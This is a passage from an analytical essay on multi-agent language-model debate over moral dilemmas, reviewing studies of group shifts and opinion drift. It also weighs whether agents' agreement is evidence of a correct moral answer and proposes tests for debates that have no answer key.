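Groups gave higher ratings than single agents. The increase was concentrated in *personal* dilemmas, in which someone must harm another person directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. Ratings did not change significantly in *impersonal* dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result. For personal dilemmas, the fitted effect was 0.59 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. If a single agent would rate an action 5 or above 30% of the time, an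 agent in a group would do so about 44% of the time.

All six models shifted in the same direction. The effect was largest in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 and smallest in GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three. Across all the models, though, the effect didn't differ significantly between pairs and groups of three.

Simple copying wouldn't produce this result, because it leaves the average rating unchanged. The discussion may have supplied persuasive arguments or strengthened a leaning the copies already shared, as in Okawa's model. Extra reflection might also explain part of the shift, because the single agents didn't get six rounds to reconsider their ratings alone.

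### Is it the same shift that happens in human groups?

Psychologists have found a similar shift in people, who also approve more of sacrificing one person when they decide in groups. They have proposed several causes, including reduced stress and a stronger sense of social connection. A recent human study tried to separate three explanations by varying whether an action did the most good and whether it broke a moral rule:

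- If groups care more about consequences, they should approve more of whatever does the most good.
- If they care less about moral rules, they should approve more of breaking them.
- If they are less reluctant to act, they should approve more of acting, whatever the results.

The study supported only the first explanation. Human groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but they weren't less attached to rules or more inclined to act.

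Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models the same kind of questionnaire. When they combined all six models, approval rose significantly only for actions that did the most good and also respected the rules. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But an average over several models can resemble human responses even when the individual models' responses do not, and here the individual models behaved differently. GPT-4.1 groups became more approving only of actions that did the most good by breaking a rule. Llama 3.3 groups became more approving of beneficial rule-breaking too, but also of some decisions with the worst overall outcomes.

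These explanations are much less certain than the shift itself. The combined result and the one for GPT-4.1 only just reached statistical significance, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.049, and making several comparisons increased the likelihood of getting such values by chance. A second questionnaire, which measures equal concern for everyone separately from willingness to inflict harm, gave inconsistent results. Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups showed more equal concern overall, but their table shows equal concern falling in three models and not changing significantly in the other three. It also shows willingness to harm rising in five of the six.

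Another difference from human discussions was that features such as emotional language and a focus on harm, which help predict how utilitarian people's judgments will be, did not help predict the models' judgments.

### Drifting back to a default view

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) tested whether two agents are persuading each other when their opinions move closer together. They paired copies of a model, assigned each an opinion on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and had them discuss a statement for five rounds. The 12 statements included claims that abortions should be legal, that the global distribution of wealth is fair, and that only people who believe in God can be moral. Others concerned climate change, vaccination, and whether pizza is better than sushi.

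After each round they asked both agents for their opinions, without keeping the question in the agents' memory. They then fitted an equation for how opinions change. If we leave out some smaller terms and the way the effects fade over time, the change in agent $i$'s opinion is

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha(x_j - x_i) + \beta(b - x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is its own opinion, $x_j$ is its partner's, and $b$ is a point towards which the model tends to drift on that topic. The strength of the partner's influence is $\alpha$, and the strength of the drift is $\beta$.

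Suppose two agents start at −1 and +2 and ignore each other ($\alpha = 0$), but each moves halfway towards a default view of +1 in every round. After one round they are at 0 and +1.5, and after two they are at +0.5 and +1.25. The gap between them has fallen from 3 to 0.75. Someone who saw only the gap would think they were finding common ground, although neither had influenced the other.

The real agents weren't this unresponsive, but in all six models drift explained more of their changes in opinion than any other factor. Opinions usually moved most in the first round or two, then settled near a point that depended on the topic. That point was often close to the opinion the model gave when asked without an assigned starting view. On topics with a scientific consensus, the agents drifted strongly towards that consensus, while on matters of taste they ended up closer to neutral.

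In another experiment, Brockers and colleagues further trained one model, Mixtral, on Telegram messages with different views about climate change. The position its agents drifted towards shifted in the direction of the views in the messages. So further training can change where a discussion ends up, even if the discussion format stays the same.

The wording of the statement also affected the results for some models. An agent with a settled opinion should reverse its answer when "not" is added to the statement. But on whether Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky, agents built on one version of Mixtral tended to agree with either wording. This tendency to agree was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, where it was about as large as the drift. It was close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and Qwen2.5 7B tended to disagree instead. So for some models, debating whether abortion should be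 legal and debating whether it should not be legal could give inconsistent answers.

Unlike in the other models, partners' influence on an agent's opinion tended to be stronger than the drift in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the most capable models in the study. But this was partly because their opinions moved so little, and Grok's agents ended about as far apart as they had begun.

Other studies also suggest that models' own leanings influence their discussions. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) reports different biases in different models when they discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents from some model families moved outside the group's initial range of views. Averaging the initial opinions would have kept the agents within that range, so something else must have influenced them.

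### Similar values before any debate

If different models have similar default views, they may agree without influencing each other. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values of ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four actions that reflected different values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. They calculated how often each model chose each of ten values.

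The models' value profiles were almost identical, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, where 1 means a perfect linear match. Among 47 human participants, correlations between individuals ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this human variation is probably noise, since each person answered only about 110 scenario questions. But the average human profile correlated with the models' profiles at 0.99.

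The models may have answered individual questions differently even though their profiles are similar. Suppose one model chooses benevolence on the first question and security on the second, while another does the reverse. Their profiles are identical, but they disagree on both questions. This may be why models with such similar values can still disagree about particular cases, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen's three models did on a third to a half of their first verdicts.

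The similarity may also come partly from the questions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote the possible actions, and those written for some values may simply have been better advice, which would lead both people and models to favour those values. Huang and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire about their values, and the answers correlated with the models' choices at only about 0.3. A model's questionnaire answers therefore predict poorly which actions it will recommend.

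### Encouraging agreement with and without an answer key

Designers can also increase agreement by how they set up a discussion. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had pairs of agents debate topics from another Reddit forum, Change My View. In 362 debates between copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B, one agent played an analyst concerned with evidence and the other an ethicist concerned with values. Nobody told them to agree, but their final statements had an average similarity of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven, out of a maximum of 1. In a second experiment, a different model played two contrarians, and their final statements were more alike when the moderator's role was to build consensus than when it was neutral.

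Reza measured how similar the texts were, though, and two statements about the same topic can use very similar wording even if one supports a proposal and the other opposes it. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents agreed.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured agreement more directly by comparing multiple-choice answers. They also used this method on opinion polls and on questions with right answers. Each team had three different models, which answered alone and then revised twice. The prompts described how favourably the agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other, or how readily they followed each other's proposals. The researchers set all these relations to either fully positive or fully negative.

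On the poll questions, positive relations led to more consensus than negative ones in all six comparisons (two teams and three kinds of relation). Positive relations led to more consensus than prompts that didn't mention relations in only two of the six. Much of the difference between positive and negative relations therefore came from hostile framing that discouraged agreement.

The MMLU-Pro results show how much of the additional agreement was correct, most clearly for a team of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mixtral 8x22B, whose prompts described how readily each agent followed the others. The table covers questions on which the team initially disagreed. The share of correct consensus is calculated from the printed rates.

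| Outcome after initial disagreement | Negative relations | Positive relations |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus on any answer | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Consensus on the right answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Consensus on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |

Compared with negative relations, positive relations doubled the rate of correct consensus and nearly tripled the rate of wrong consensus. As a result, a consensus was right 58% of the time under positive relations and 67% under negative ones. Consensus was less reliable under positive relations in all six comparisons on MMLU-Pro, but the results on GPQA were mixed. Across the two benchmarks, final accuracy was lower with positive relations than with no mention of relations in 10 of 12 comparisons.

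If the same thing happened on a moral question, we would see only the first row of the table.

One benchmark with an answer key, HH-RLHF, concerns values. It tests whether agents can predict which chatbot replies people prefer, not whether those preferences are right. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 7B scored about the same as guessing, with or without debate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote scored 49.7%. Debate scored between 52.3% and 52.7% when every agent read all the others, 54.0% when agents read only some of the others, and between 44.3% and 49.0% when it ran through a central agent.

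With only 300 pairs of replies, each score has a standard error of about three points. Debate's small lead could easily be due to chance, so this benchmark gives little support to the idea that discussion works better on values than on facts.

### Results with newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their findings may not apply to newer models that reason before they answer. The closest thing to a replication on similar material is *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 as well as GPT-4.1. The models judged whether the poster was wrong in 710 Reddit dilemmas on which human judges had disagreed. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting answer of yes or no, then discussed the case with copies of the same model for three rounds.

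The agents' answers became more alike, and their final positions stayed close to the model's own default views, much as Brockers and colleagues had found. The agents also stopped mentioning some facts that mattered to the case. After three rounds in which every agent read all the others, GPT-4.1 teams mentioned about 47% of the important facts, Gemini 3 teams 77%, and Qwen 3.5 teams 78%. When agents passed messages along a chain instead, GPT-4.1's figure fell to 36%, while those for the newer models hardly changed.

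Some of this loss may be harmless, because agents may stop repeating a fact that everyone has accepted. Deciding which facts are important is also partly subjective, and human checkers agreed with the labels about 77% of the time. But someone who read only the final messages would miss some of the considerations that made the case difficult, and might think it simpler than it was.

Newer models don't always move towards each other. In Qian's debates on survey questions, which included copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, agents rarely changed their first choice. Claude and Gemini often changed theirs in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates, but the questions and formats were too different to attribute the contrast to the models. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) similarly argues that researchers studying simulated opinions need to vary the language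 model while keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

The shift towards harming one person to help many appeared even in QwQ and Qwen3, which reason before answering. But the evidence on speaking order comes entirely from models that weren't using extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest model in those debates, ran with its thinking mode switched off.

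## Is agreement evidence that a moral answer is right?

Models that debate moral questions usually end up agreeing, and it is tempting to conclude that the debate has improved their answers. The argument goes like this:

1. On questions with an answer key, agents who debate converge, and their answers become more accurate.
2. On moral questions, agents who debate also converge.
3. So debate probably makes their moral answers more accurate too.

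The two observations are broadly true, but the conclusion follows only if whatever makes debate more accurate on arithmetic also operates when agents agree about ethics.

### What carries over from questions with known answers

Debating agents usually beat a single agent on questions with known answers. But a vote among the same number of independent answers does about as well, so most of the gain comes from pooling answers. Discussion can also increase agreement without improving accuracy, as it did for two of the three models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested.

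We could therefore expect mainly the benefit of a vote to carry over to moral questions, and a vote helps only if the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose that in 70% of its independent answers, a model says the writer of a Reddit post did nothing wrong. A majority vote among five answers is then right 84% of the time if the writer did nothing wrong, but only 16% of the time if the writer was at fault. For an arithmetic problem, we can check the answer key to see whether the most common answer is right. For the Reddit post, we can't tell from the 70%, and collecting more answers wouldn't help, because a larger vote would only make the same verdict more likely.

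Sachdeva and van Nuenen's agents mostly reached consensus on moral questions, but often because one model gave way to another, and the verdict depended on which model spoke first. If a different speaking order would have produced a different verdict, the agreement is weak evidence of who was at fault.

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, start from much the same record and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They accept that voting accounts for most of debate's gains on questions with known answers. They argue that its real value lies in questions where better reasoning could in principle overturn any position, as in ethics. In their system, each agent keeps an explicit map of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives each of them a strength between 0 and 1. Other agents attack the weak points, an adjudicator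 scores the exchange, and the agents revise. Each agent tries to raise the strength of its overall thesis, which at the default settings is

$$s = \bar{s} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average strength of its $n$ claims. Four claims with an average strength of 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.64, and nine such claims give 0.72.

This makes it much easier to see what an agent's view depends on. But a high score means only that the thesis has many claims that the agent still rates highly after criticism, which could also be true of a mistaken moral theory. Giovannelli and Kent point out that a utilitarian and a deontologist (who judges acts by whether they respect moral duties) can reach opposite judgments from the same facts. In their experiments, the adjudicator's value system determined the overall direction of the debate, so a system like this can show what follows from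 a set of values, but someone has to choose the values first.

### The same transcripts with the answers reversed

Suppose that, of 100 first answers to questions about blame, 60 clear the person concerned and 40 blame them. During the debates, 16 answers change from blaming to clearing and 6 change the other way, leaving 70 that clear and 30 that blame. The table shows how well the debates did under two extreme assumptions about the truth.

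| Number of answers | If nobody was at fault | If everybody was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the debate | 60 | 40 |
| Right after the debate | 70 | 30 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 6 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6 | 16 |

If we swapped the right and wrong answers, every correction (a change from wrong to right) would become a subversion (a change from right to wrong). The transcripts, the number of rounds and how often the agents reached consensus would all stay the same, so we can't use them to tell whether a debate moved toward the right answer or away from it.

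We could reverse the answers to arithmetic problems in the same way, but we can do the sums ourselves to find out which answers are correct. For some moral questions, we can also tell that one answer is wrong. If the agents agreed that torturing someone for fun was acceptable, nearly everyone would reject their verdict, however the debate had gone. But then we are relying on our own moral judgment and learning nothing from the agents' agreement. Our judgment is also least reliable in disputed cases, where people would most want help from a debate.

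This shows that agreement may still be evidence, but only if there is some other reason to think the agents are good at moral questions. Under the jury theorem, that support would have to include a correct answer, voters who are right more often than not, and independent errors.

### The jury theorem's conditions in ethics

The theorem needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes or what they say to each other before voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems, moral standards that a society has constructed for itself can serve as the correct answer, provided they were in place before the decision, so the theorem doesn't require moral facts that hold for everyone everywhere. Judgments of taste may have no correct answer, and people disagree about whether moral judgments have one.

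Even if moral facts exist, agreement is hard to interpret when the question is unclear. "Who was at fault?" could mean who broke a rule, who caused the harm, or who ought to apologise, and these may be different people. Agents who agree on a verdict may all be answering just one of these questions, or each may be answering a different one. Some moral questions may also have no definite answer, though agents could still reach consensus on them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon allows for such questions in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), because in his view moral judgments depend on facts about reasons, and those facts may not settle every case.

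The second condition is competence, which with five possible verdicts means that an agent must be more likely to choose the right one than any particular wrong one. We usually judge competence by track record, but without an answer key there is no track record. Language models learn from human writing, and people have been badly wrong about ethics before. Every copy of a model trained only on data from a society that accepted slavery might consistently defend slavery.

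Competence on easy moral questions wouldn't show that models are reliable on hard ones. They might be right about nearly all cases of pointless cruelty and still do worse than chance on hard dilemmas. Sachdeva and van Nuenen deliberately chose conflicts on which commenters disagreed, so a model's record on clear cases would be a weak guide to its accuracy on these.

Suppose we are unsure whether the models are competent on some question. We think there is an 80% chance that they lean towards the right verdict, in which case each independent answer is right 70% of the time. There is a 20% chance that they lean the wrong way, and then each is right 30% of the time. Overall, a single answer is right 62% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 70% of the time, and a very large vote is right 80% of the time. More votes can't raise this figure, because they only show more precisely which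 way the models lean. More generally, according to the encyclopedia, the accuracy of a majority vote in a large group of equally competent voters approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

The third condition, independence, requires different sources of error. Copies of one model share their sources, and different models may share many of them too. Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) examined this in *DS@GT ARC at Touché* by having six models from three companies rate 4,000 debate responses for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Human annotators had also rated responses for these qualities. The average correlation was 0.844 between the ratings of two Claude models and 0.772 between those of two GPT models.

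This agreement did not reliably match the annotators' judgments. In one debate, a simulated user argued that the Earth is not flat, and the system meant to oppose the user argued for the same side. The annotators failed the system's response on all four qualities, but all six models, which came from three companies, passed it on all four. Across the full set, all six did worse than the organisers' simple baseline at predicting the annotators' ratings of one quality, which concerns truthfulness and support. The models may have understood the criteria differently from the annotators, so some of these differences may not be mistakes. But someone who had only the models' ratings would have seen the models agree, with no sign that the annotators disagreed with them.

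Discussion doesn't necessarily weaken the case for trusting a group. The encyclopedia suggests that discussion usually makes individual voters more competent, because they share evidence and ways of thinking that others lacked. But it adds that groups gain little from discussion if their members already have similar knowledge and reason in similar ways. Huang and colleagues found that ten models from American and Chinese companies had almost identical value profiles, so even a group of different models may gain less from discussing ethics than we would expect.

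### If moral facts are independent of opinion

What agreement can show also depends on what makes a moral answer right. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, agreement can't make an answer right, but it can be evidence that the answer is right, just as agreement among several thermometers is evidence about the temperature.

In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith used this idea to defend moral realism. He pointed out that moral argument has often ended entrenched disagreements, for example about slavery and women's rights, and suggested that the best explanation was that people were discovering moral truths. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that this depends on why people agreed. An argument has led someone to the truth only if it is sound and they changed their mind because they recognised that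 it is sound.

Hassan describes several other ways argument can produce agreement. A skilled speaker can win people over with a bad argument. People may be afraid to disagree with the majority. In an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room gave very different estimates of how far a spot of light had moved, but their estimates converged when they heard one another's. People may also reach agreement because those with the best objections lack the power or information to press them.

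Like people, Hao and colleagues' agents often adopted a peer's answer without seeing any argument for it, though models have no obvious counterpart to the fear of standing out. In moral debates, models that changed their answers less readily had more influence over the verdict, whether or not their reasons were better.

We can express Hassan's point as a ratio. When agents agree on a verdict, the odds that it is right should change as follows:

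$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{they agree on it, if it is right})}{P(\text{they agree on it, if it is wrong})}.$$

Suppose a verdict is equally likely to be right or wrong before the agents debate it. If they would agree on it 90% of the time if it were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong, their agreement makes it 75% likely to be right. If they would agree on it 85% of the time even if it were wrong, their agreement makes it only 51% likely to be right. On arithmetic, experimenters can estimate both rates of agreement using the answer key. On moral questions, the rate of agreement on wrong verdicts is the harder one to estimate, and shared training data and conformity both raise it.

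The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Hassan quotes, doubted that ethics could work like science in this respect. He thought that people might well converge in their ethical outlook, but not because the way things really are had guided them there. A moral realist who rejects this would need to explain how moral facts influenced the models' verdicts, perhaps through human writers who had recognised those facts, and show that this influence was stronger than the others.

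### If the right answer is what we would accept after ideal reflection

On a second account, whether a moral answer is right depends on what people would accept if they were fully informed and had made their views as coherent as possible. Agreement among these ideal reasoners is part of what makes an answer right. Agreement among real agents matters only as evidence of what ideal reasoners would accept.

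Smith's 1994 theory was of this kind. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains that it was demanding because it counted an outcome as desirable only if every possible reasoner whose beliefs and desires could withstand rational criticism would want it. Smith asks us to imagine that every actual person wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, and their desires might be perfectly coherent. But their agreement would still be arbitrary, because there could have been people who all wanted something else.

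Agreement among today's models could be arbitrary in the same way. They might all give the same verdict because their developers used similar text and methods, when models built differently would have given another. To learn what ideal reflection leads to, we would want to see whether agents with very different starting values reached the same verdict after considering the same facts and arguments. Such agreement would be much stronger evidence than agreement from the start among copies of one model.

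Philosophers dispute whether ideal reasoners would all agree. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Michael Smith had not justified the claim that they would, or the claim that moral reasons require such agreement. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argued that we can take our moral commitments seriously without expecting every rational agent to share them. Smith now concedes that his original argument for convergence fails, but he still thinks that all reflective agents have the same basic moral obligations. He tries to derive these from what it is to be an agent, instead of from the moral judgments people start with.

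### If a fair procedure makes an answer right

The third account gives agreement its largest role. Rawls (1999) points out in *A Theory of Justice* that if people freely make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. He calls this *pure procedural justice*, because no standard apart from the procedure determines which result is fair. A criminal trial, by contrast, can be fair and still reach the wrong verdict, because there is a fact about whether the defendant committed the crime.

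If some moral questions work like this, a fair discussion could help make its own conclusion right. The jury theorem wouldn't apply to them, because it requires a correct answer that exists before the discussion. So we can't defend a debate's verdict by claiming both that the agents probably discovered the right answer and that their agreement made it right.

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, argues that agreement after a rational discussion is only evidence that a factual claim is true, but it helps make a moral norm valid. On his account, a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, its foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values. They must agree because the reasons convince them, so a bargain in which each side looks after its own interests doesn't count.

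Under these rules, it matters a great deal who takes part. Habermas criticises Kant for assuming that each of us can test a norm alone by imagining ourselves in everyone else's situation. He thinks people in a diverse society have to test it together, each from their own understanding of themselves and the world, and that nobody can say "yes" or "no" for someone else.

Copies of one model are poor parties to such an agreement. In ADEPT, the system for debating ventilator rules, models play roles such as an intensive-care nurse and a disability-rights advocate. These roles may raise considerations that a single answer would miss, but no real nurse or disabled person has accepted anything when the personas vote. The model playing them has, as far as we know, no stake in who gets a ventilator, and ADEPT's designers chose which roles to include. Rawls uses gambling to argue that a fair procedure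 makes the result fair only if people actually carry it out, since almost any distribution of money *could* have come from fair bets. A simulated agreement between patients therefore can't stand in for a real one.

Some procedural theories do rely on imagined agreement. In Rawls's own theory of justice, the right principles are those that people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. One careful reasoner or a group of models could try to work out what they would choose. The models' agreement would be evidence about that hypothetical choice, but it wouldn't make the principles right. The strength of the evidence would depend on how competent the models are at predicting the choice.

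The terms of the discussion matter as much as the participants. Scanlon compares two ways of requiring that moral rules be justifiable to everyone. In the philosopher Gerald Gaus's version, each person must have enough reason to accept a rule by their own standards, so one person who thinks the poor don't deserve help could block a duty to help them. In Scanlon's version, that person's reasons for rejecting the duty must be weighed against the reasons of those who need help, and may be too weak to block it.

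Scanlon's contractualism also gives agreement a smaller role than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism quotes his principle that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon now partly regrets the name, because he thinks morality rests on the reasons people have for rejecting rules, whether or not they have agreed to anything. A good objection on behalf of one affected person could therefore outweigh the agreement of any number of agents. On this view, models would be more useful for finding objections than for reaching consensus.

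### Repairing the parts we can check

The best case for moral debate doesn't rely on agreement at all. Moral arguments contain many claims that aren't moral, and people can check those. Suppose a hospital proposes to give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, using a score based on their medical records. A debate might reveal three kinds of problem:

- a false premise, such as the assumption that the score predicts survival
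- an invalid step, such as sliding from "most likely to survive" to "likely to live longest afterwards"
- an inconsistency, if the hospital also says that disability should never count against a patient, but the score counts it

Correcting any of these would be a real improvement and could change the verdict. If the score doesn't predict survival, this argument for using it fails, whatever anyone's values are. Debate has some record of success at similar tasks. Chen and colleagues' evidence-based protocol, in which a program checked the agents' quotations, found errors better than a vote among samples from the same two models. Giovannelli and Kent's system also suits this work well, because no claim can be stronger than the weakest point it depends on, so an agent that lowers the strength of a doubtful premise also limits every claim that rests on it.

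How much this helps depends on how many moral disagreements come from such mistakes. Hassan calls a disagreement *fundamental* if it would persist among people who were rational, willing to respond to evidence, and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Debate could do a lot to resolve disagreements that aren't fundamental, but we don't know what share of moral disagreements those are. The same checks might also work as well without discussion, for example if each agent looked for errors on its own.

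Checking for consistency also can't tell us what to do about every conflict it reveals. Take these three claims:

1. We should always do whatever saves the most lives.
2. It would be wrong to push one person to their death to save five.
3. Pushing that person would save the most lives.

The three claims can't all be true. A debate could show this, and it could also check the third claim if that claim is a matter of fact. Once we confirm the third claim, we still have to give up either the first or the second, and logic doesn't determine which. A utilitarian can drop the second and a deontologist the first, and each ends up with a consistent view.

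Real moral views contain many such conflicts. Ten conflicts with two possible resolutions each would allow up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ consistent combinations. Resolving one conflict limits how we can resolve others, which would rule out many of these combinations, but more than one might remain.

Philosophers who rely on this method recognise the problem. Scanlon says that when a moral theory conflicts with a firm judgment, we may revise the judgment, revise the theory, or replace the theory, and he rules out none of these in advance. He also warns that a consistent set of moral judgments might just be a tidy version of the rules our society taught us. Rawls asked whether there is only one reflective equilibrium, or whether where we end up depends on the judgments we start from and the course our reflection takes. He thought it useless to speculate about the answer, and assumed for his purposes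 that careful people would either reach roughly the same principles or divide along a few traditional lines.

Smith illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are both excellent at their job. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. It would be circular to define the ideal reasoner as the one who started from true moral premises, because ideal reasoning was supposed to tell us which moral claims are true. Smith once hoped to disqualify bad reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't say what either was without assuming which moral conclusions were right.

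When models debate, we would like to discount agreement that comes from conformity. If the task is arithmetic, we can check whether an agent that refuses to change its answer is right. A disputed moral question has no agreed answer to check against, so one observer may see such an agent as principled and another may see it as arrogant.

*convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a blog post, defends moral truth by pointing out that the same worry applies to beliefs we hold on the basis of reasoning alone. Two people who start with very different beliefs about what reason shows might also end up disagreeing, yet most of us don't conclude that there is no truth about such matters. It seems right that the existence of several stable end points doesn't prove they are all equally good. But if there are several, reaching one of them, or agreeing with others who have reached it, isn't enough to show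 that it is the right one.

When moral reasoning can end in several different positions, agreement among copies of one model is especially uninformative. The copies start with much the same judgments and probably tend to give up the same ones when they find a conflict. If they all arrive at utilitarianism, or all at contractualism, the most likely explanation is that they started with similar judgments.

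### Progress or drift?

Keshmirian and colleagues' main finding was that groups of models were more willing than single agents to approve of harming one person directly to help several others. It is hard to tell whether this change is an improvement. A utilitarian might say that discussion helped the agents overcome a reluctance to cause harm directly, when what matters is how many people survive. A deontologist might say that the agents started with a sound rule against using people in this way, and that talking to copies of themselves weakened their commitment to it.

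The agents' ratings and the quality of their arguments are consistent with both moral progress and drift for some other reason. Keshmirian and colleagues had an ethics expert evaluate a small sample of the arguments and a language model evaluate a larger one. The arguments were highly coherent and matched the agents' own ratings. Agents making moral progress should argue coherently, but agents that had drifted could also produce coherent arguments for their new position. Human groups shift in the same direction, but that doesn't settle the question because people could also be either making progress or drifting.

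If the groups had made progress by becoming better utilitarians, we would expect them to show more equal concern for everyone and to reject the decisions with the worst outcomes. It is unclear whether they showed more equal concern, because Keshmirian and colleagues report an overall rise that their figures for the individual models don't seem to match. But Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to some of the worst outcomes, so those groups didn't become consistent utilitarians. Anyone who calls the shift a distortion still has to assume that the single agents' ratings were right to begin with, which this result doesn't show.

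Keshmirian and colleagues call the shift concerning. They also say some of its possible causes are easier to defend than others, since legal systems value impartiality but would treat a general tendency to break rules as a risk. Many people would agree, but this is the researchers' moral judgment rather than a result of their study.

Each of the three accounts of moral correctness requires different evidence. If moral facts are independent of opinion, we need to know whether good arguments caused the shift, and nobody has yet shown what caused it. If ideal reflection determines the answer, we should compare the groups with single agents given as much time to reconsider, and test whether agents that start with opposed moral views reach the same answer. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest varying the agents' starting positions in this way, which might weaken or strengthen the shift. If the answer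 depends on a fair procedure, the groups' agreement is very weak evidence, because no agent had the job of speaking for the person who would be pushed.

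## How can a moral debate be tested without an answer key?

We can test a moral debate by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as who speaks first, and seeing whether the verdict changes. We can also check what the discussion contributed. Of the six tests in the table, only the last needs an answer key, and that key comes from questions outside ethics.

| Test | What to measure | What failure suggests | What passing leaves open |
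|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the debate with a vote among the agents' first answers | How often the two verdicts differ | Discussion adds nothing to the verdict | Whether the new verdicts are better |
| 2. Change the speaking order or the instructions | How often the verdict changes | The set-up helps decide the verdict | Whether a stable verdict is right |
| 3. Assign opposite starting views | Whether the debates end in the same place | The verdict depends on where the agents began | Whether the agents reasoned their way there or drifted to a default |
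| 4. Replace peers' reasons with irrelevant ones | Whether agents still change their verdicts as often | The reasons had no influence | Whether the reasons were good |
| 5. Reword or negate the question | Whether the verdict stays the same, or reverses under negation | Agents respond to the wording | Whether they judge the case fairly |
| 6. Run the debate on questions with known answers | Correction and subversion | The procedure doesn't track the truth even there | Whether it does so in ethics |

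Each test also needs a measure of random variation, because a model can give two different verdicts on the same text. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each of their experiments only once. With 1,000 dilemmas, their averages are probably reliable. But on any one dilemma, we can't tell whether the verdict changed because of a new speaking order or by chance. Running every version at least twice would help.

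### The vote, the speaking order and the instructions

Comparing a debate with a vote takes little extra work, because a debate that starts with independent answers already contains the votes. Suppose the two methods give the same verdict on 196 of 200 dilemmas. The debate's accuracy can then differ from the vote's by at most two percentage points, whatever the right verdicts are.

If the verdicts differ on 60 dilemmas instead, the changes could be good, bad or neutral. Hao and colleagues, who had an answer key, found that reading peers' reasoning changed the group's answer from wrong to right on exactly as many questions as it changed from right to wrong. The agents should also reconsider each dilemma alone, since some verdicts might have changed without any discussion.

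Speaking order affected many verdicts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, but even one model working alone can be sensitive to how a question is set up. This is a main finding of *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Four reasoning models, tested separately, did little better, with about 19% of their verdicts changing.

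These rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical set of posts. The sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so it had more borderline cases than the forum does.

When the models received the dilemma without instructions, they mostly gave supportive advice. Another model sorted this advice into verdicts, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Two human checkers agreed on the exact verdict for only 66% of a sample, but for 89% they agreed on whether the advice blamed the narrator at all.

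The format can also push models into taking sides. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions on which people disagree, such as whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would paralyse them but save four others from paralysis. The models could answer that a question was debatable, and often did. They were generally more likely to pick a side when they compared a case for each answer or judged a debate between two copies of themselves.

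These were debates before a judge, and a judge can think one side argued better without thinking the question is settled. The share of ties also depended mainly on which model judged and hardly at all on which models debated.

For multi-agent debate, this suggests giving agents an explicit "undecided" option. In an early trial without one, Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often picked a side. If agents call a question debatable when they answer alone but reach a firm verdict together, we should look for the argument that settled it. If there isn't one, the procedure has probably made the question look easier than it is.

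### Starting views and irrelevant reasons

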